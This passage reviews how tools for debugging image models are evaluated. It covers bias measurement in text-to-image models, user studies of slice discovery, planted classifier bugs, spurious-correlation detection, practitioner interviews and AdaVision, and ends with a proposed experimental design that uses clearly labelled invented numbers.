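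The same precautions apply when comparing social biases. Suppose a developer gives two text-to-image models the prompt "a portrait of a doctor", and 30 of 100 images from one model show women, as do 40 of 100 from the other. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23, so the models might not differ. With 1,000 images from each model and the same percentages, the interval would be about 6 to 14 points.

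Those intervals apply only to that prompt. A thousand portraits of doctors provide little evidence about nurses or engineers, so a claim about occupations in general needs many occupations and several prompt wordings for each. The person or program labelling the images can also create an apparent difference between models. If one model produces blurrier faces, a program that guesses "man" when uncertain will make that model look more biased.

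The developer also has to decide what the generated images should match. Bau and colleagues compare them with the training data. If 80% of the doctors in the training photographs are men, a generator that draws doctors as men 80% of the time would show no error by that standard, but a large error if the target were equal numbers of men and women. A generator that draws doctors as men 95% of the time has amplified the imbalance in its data. Retraining the first generator on more varied photographs could help, but the second produces less variety than its data contain, so the developer should also examine its training and guidance scale.

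## What studies with users show

A demonstration in which someone finds a fault is weak evidence that a visual analytics system helped, because they might have found it without the system, or the fault might not be real. Few evaluations check for both problems. The ESCAPE study came close by planting biases and giving half the participants simpler tools. ESCAPE users noticed the link between cages and cats far more often than the other participants, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

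### How developers usually evaluate their systems

In their 2023 survey of 67 systems for images, text and other data, La Rosa and colleagues recorded how developers evaluated the systems. Some systems had more than one kind of evaluation.

| Evaluation | What happens | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario | The developers work through an example themselves | 31 |
| Case study | Experts use the system, and the paper describes what they found | 24 |
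| User study with feedback | Participants solve tasks while thinking aloud, with interviews before and after | 16 |
| Case study with feedback | Participants use the system on a specific task and comment on it | 11 |
| Quantitative user study | Participants use the system and answer a questionnaire, which gives numerical results | 5 |

A usage scenario was the only evaluation for 24 of the systems. The survey doesn't count expert interviews or controlled experiments separately. It includes expert interviews in user studies with feedback. The closest category to controlled experiments is the quantitative user study, but this may also include questionnaires without a comparison group.

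In a typical case study, the developers interview a few experts, build the system to meet their needs, and then ask the same experts to try it, often with a developer guiding them. This can show that the system works on a real model and that a specialist can follow the display. It can also reveal unexpected problems, such as the mislabelled retinal scans in OoDAnalyzer's case study. But it can't show how often the system leads to a correct diagnosis, because the developers choose which sessions to describe and the experts, having helped design the tool, already know what it is good at finding.

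Studies with outside participants often collect their opinions instead of checking whether their answers are correct. For *ASAP*, a system for finding patterns in AI-generated images, nine graduate students and one postdoctoral researcher tried the tool in video calls averaging 35 minutes. They tended to start with the cells that contained many undetected fakes, which suggests that the overview guides attention as intended. They also rated the main panels highly, but people can like a display and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

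All six experts who tested *VibE* completed the task of identifying where and why a model made errors. Five began with the list of subgroups and then alternated between browsing and text search. One found outlying pictures of crab sticks, which were hard to find because the data had no label for them. Measuring the accuracy of the experts' explanations would require testing them on new images.

### How often people describe a failing group correctly

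Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested slice discovery algorithms with users. They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning and showed each of them 12 groups of 20 photographs. Each group came from one of two slice discovery algorithms, Domino or PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's errors. The screen looked the same in every case, and participants did not know the source.

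For each group, participants described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly. The model detected objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to search for matching photographs, confirmed up to 40 by hand, and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on that type of object.

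| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 descriptions that the researchers could check were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped, but about a quarter of the descriptions made with it would still have led a developer to pursue a weakness that was small or did not exist.

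Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select a group's errors and leave out its successes. Suppose a model detects 70% of all trains and also 70% of trains in snow. Out of 100 snowy trains it misses 30, and an algorithm could fill a slice with 20 of those. Every photograph would fit the description "trains in snow", although snow doesn't affect how often the model detects trains.

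Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each group, and for the two algorithms, all three gave the same description only 25% of the time. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. A case study with one expert includes only that expert's interpretation, which others may not share.

The study used a fixed grid of photographs, so it may underestimate what people can do with an interactive system. Several participants wanted to see the model's results on more images, and one wanted to retrieve other images to test a description. VibE's text search allows this, so a VibE user could find out that the model detected most snowy trains, which the study's participants had no way to do.

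### Looking for planted bugs in a bird classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave practitioners an interactive tool and a ten-species bird classifier with known faults. They had chosen its training images so that, for instance, every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and most pine grosbeaks were red males. They also planted shortcuts that still produced correct answers, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them.

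Eighteen people with machine learning experience each spent an hour with the tool. It offered a confusion matrix, saliency maps, text search and lists of the features the model used for each species. The lists were based on crowd workers' descriptions of the regions highlighted by saliency maps. Participants thought aloud and proposed a remedy for each bug. They earned one point for identifying a bug and a suitable remedy, or half a point for the bug alone.

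Participants found 3.5 bugs on average, and the most successful found seven. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it is unclear how many bugs they would have found without it. The researchers also raised four specific failures in the later part of each session, and participants seldom considered that the model might have reached a correct answer through a shortcut until someone prompted them. The paper's plots leave out three very experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs, on the grounds that their approach to debugging did not fit the tool. Leaving them out makes the experienced group look more successful than it was.

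Some participants wrongly assumed that regions highlighted in correctly classified images must be good evidence, so they judged different regions in misclassified images to be irrelevant. Others formed a theory from a few images and did not check it. One participant decided early that the model relied on colour, found supporting examples in several species, and stopped looking for other bugs.

Participants who used several kinds of explanation could catch some of these errors. The lists of features showed whether a pattern was common, while individual saliency maps explained rare cases. For example, the lists showed that the model used red to recognise pine grosbeaks, and a saliency map revealed that unusual brightness had made one American goldfinch look red. But only half the participants used the text search, although it was well suited to checking a theory. Participants with little experience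 of computer vision often did not know where to start.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Participants in a debugging study expect to find bugs. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) instead tested whether explanations help people notice a shortcut they have no reason to suspect.

The researchers trained faulty models by adding a signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm the fault, they added the same signal to images of other classes. A model counted as faulty if this changed more than 85% of its predictions to the chosen class, and as sound if each signal changed less than 10%.

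In the user study, 200 people judged models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three explanations:

- **SmoothGrad** averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image.
- **TCAV** measures the influence of chosen concepts.
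- **Influence functions** rank training images by their effect on a prediction.

Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
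| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. Unwarned participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV did give the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one. This is weak evidence that these explanations helped, because warned participants with no explanation rated the faulty model one point above the sound one. A lower rating also doesn't mean that the person identified the shortcut.

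Computational tests on medical images help explain the result. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, saliency maps highlighted it for the faulty model. But they also tended to highlight it for sound models that ignored the tag, so a user could easily raise a false alarm. If the X-ray had no tag, the maps gave little sign of the fault. No saliency method reliably revealed the blurred background. TCAV produced fewer false alarms, but its scores for ordinary concepts looked much the same for sound and faulty models, so the user had to think of testing the tag itself.

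Cutting images into segments and testing each one as a concept did not solve this problem. The segmentation programs isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and worked poorly for stripes and blur. ConceptExplainer also builds its concepts from segments, so it could miss such shortcuts.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score types of explanation by their ability to expose an unknown spurious correlation, and argues that some of these methods may be effective. Such a score can show that explanations contain information about a shortcut, but people may still overlook it. An interactive system could help by placing images with and without the tag side by side, which the 2022 experiment did not test.

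### What practitioners check before deployment

People at work may look for fewer faults than participants in an experiment. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations. The researchers described a model that recognises rooms to help blind people, showed the practitioners some of its predictions, and asked how they would decide whether it was ready for use.

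The description contained a hint of a problem, because the training photographs came from the web and mostly showed attractive, well-lit rooms, whereas users would take ordinary pictures at home. Only two practitioners worried about changes such as poorer lighting. Most started with the confusion matrix and the most common errors, and only six were concerned about confident mistakes, the unknown unknowns that OoDAnalyzer is designed to find. Among those with moderate or extensive computer vision experience, 75% discussed searching for hidden faults only after being prompted.

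Some practitioners saw no need to look for shortcuts, arguing that a model may use any feature as long as it performs well on representative images. That is reasonable if such images are available, but privacy rules or contracts can prevent a team from collecting them. Practitioners also had no common standard for deciding when a model was ready, and they generally did not use the debugging tools researchers had developed.

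These interviews describe what people said they would do, not what they did on a real project. Even so, a controlled study that asks participants to search for hidden faults may overstate how many they would find in ordinary work. The ten designers, user researchers and product managers interviewed for *fAIlureNotes* (2023) also had trouble forming hypotheses about a vision model's errors. A system that suggests where to look could help more than one that only displays what the user selects.

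### When a language model suggests where to look

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaVision, a system for testing image models. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user then marks the model's answers as right or wrong. The next search favours pictures similar to the failures, and a small classifier moves likely failures to the top. GPT-3 suggests further topics, such as unusual conditions that might make a stop sign hard to see.

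Forty people with graduate-level training used AdaVision to test image classifiers, object detectors or captioning models. Each person spent one round of 15 to 20 minutes with the full version and another with a simpler one, in random order. The simpler version had the same text search but no suggested topics, adaptive search or automatic sorting. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full version and rated the work as easier.

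A search for pictures similar to earlier failures can return the same bug many times, so the variety of bugs found is a better measure than the number of failures. Twelve of the 40 participants found at least two separate bugs with AdaVision, but only one did so with the simpler version. The simpler version lacked all three aids, so the comparison does not show how much GPT-3 contributed. In a separate test on 12 topics, the adaptive search alone found more failures than an ordinary text search.

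Gao and colleagues also compared the topics people found using AdaVision with automatically generated captions for Domino's slices. They retrieved new images for each topic or caption and measured how often a large vision transformer failed on them. The failure rate was 28.5% for the topics and 7% to 9% for the captions. The caption figure excludes captions that were nonsensical or did not mention the object, which made up 62% of one captioning method's output and 33% of the other's.

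This does not contradict Domino's good result with the 15 students, who looked at the slices, wrote their own descriptions and were studying a weaker model. Domino's slices may be useful to a person even if a program describes them badly. Newer language models write better captions, but a caption can still describe the scene without identifying what caused the errors. One caption sensibly described a woman on a chair holding a broom, yet the model failed on only 10% of new images that fitted it.

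Researchers have also begun to use language models in place of human participants. Gu and colleagues and Chiaburu and colleagues did this to test explanations of learned features. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they cannot show whether a person would understand the display, get tired or stop after one convincing example.

### In defence of case studies

Open-ended exploration is hard to study in a controlled experiment because there is no list of correct findings to score participants against. Researchers can plant faults and count how many each participant finds, but they may then give no credit for real faults that they didn't plant. Johnson and colleagues showed that researchers can check every unexpected finding, but this requires many new images and a lot of manual work.

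Suitable participants are also scarce. If half of all users would find a certain fault with ordinary tools and 70% would find it with a new system, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few teams could recruit 186 retinal specialists. Testing practitioners on their own models would be more realistic, but Balayn and colleagues note that participants would have to share their data, that annotation is expensive, and that the cases would differ between participants.

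Some case studies, including OoDAnalyzer's, also end in a measured improvement. The result is stronger when researchers compare it with the effect of a similar change made without a diagnosis. Gao and colleagues made this comparison by retraining the large vision transformer on 600 images from 30 topics that AdaVision users had found and, separately, on 600 ordinary images of the same objects.

| Training | Accuracy on new images from the 30 topics | Accuracy on ImageNet |
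|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.6% | 88.4% |
| Extra ordinary images | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| Extra images from the 30 topics | 91.2% | 88.4% |

Ordinary images produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points of improvement. The remaining 8.7 points are a fairer estimate of what the diagnoses added. This kind of test doesn't require a large group of experts, so developers could add it to almost any case study in which they retrain a model.

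### Separating the display from the algorithm

Most of these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the display. The study of 15 students changed the algorithm but not the display, and AdaVision's study changed the automatic help but kept the basic search. ESCAPE's users had both a richer display and more automatic analysis than the other group.

An experiment could separate the two by testing each kind of analysis with each kind of screen. The numbers below are invented and show the average number of real faults participants find in an hour.

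| Order of the misclassified images | Plain list | Linked views |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Comparing the complete system with a random list would give a difference of 2.5 faults. In the table, the algorithm accounts for 2.0 of these and the linked views for 0.5. If the bottom-right figure were 6.0, the linked views would add 0.5 faults to a random list but 2.0 to the algorithm's selection, so the combined effect would be larger than the sum of the separate effects.

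Participants should not have helped design the system, and they should operate it themselves after the same amount of training. Each person could use all four versions in random order, with a different model for each, so the study would need fewer people. Some models should contain planted faults and others only faults that arose naturally. At least one should have no faults, to show how often the display leads people to report problems that do not exist.

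Researchers would then test every reported fault on images that neither the participants nor the algorithm had seen. The researchers would not know which version had produced each report. They should count false reports as well as real faults, since a display that doubles both may waste more time than it saves. In a fifth condition, they could give the same images to a language model and test its descriptions the same way. If the model found as many real faults as people using linked views, developers could reserve human inspection for the cases it missed.
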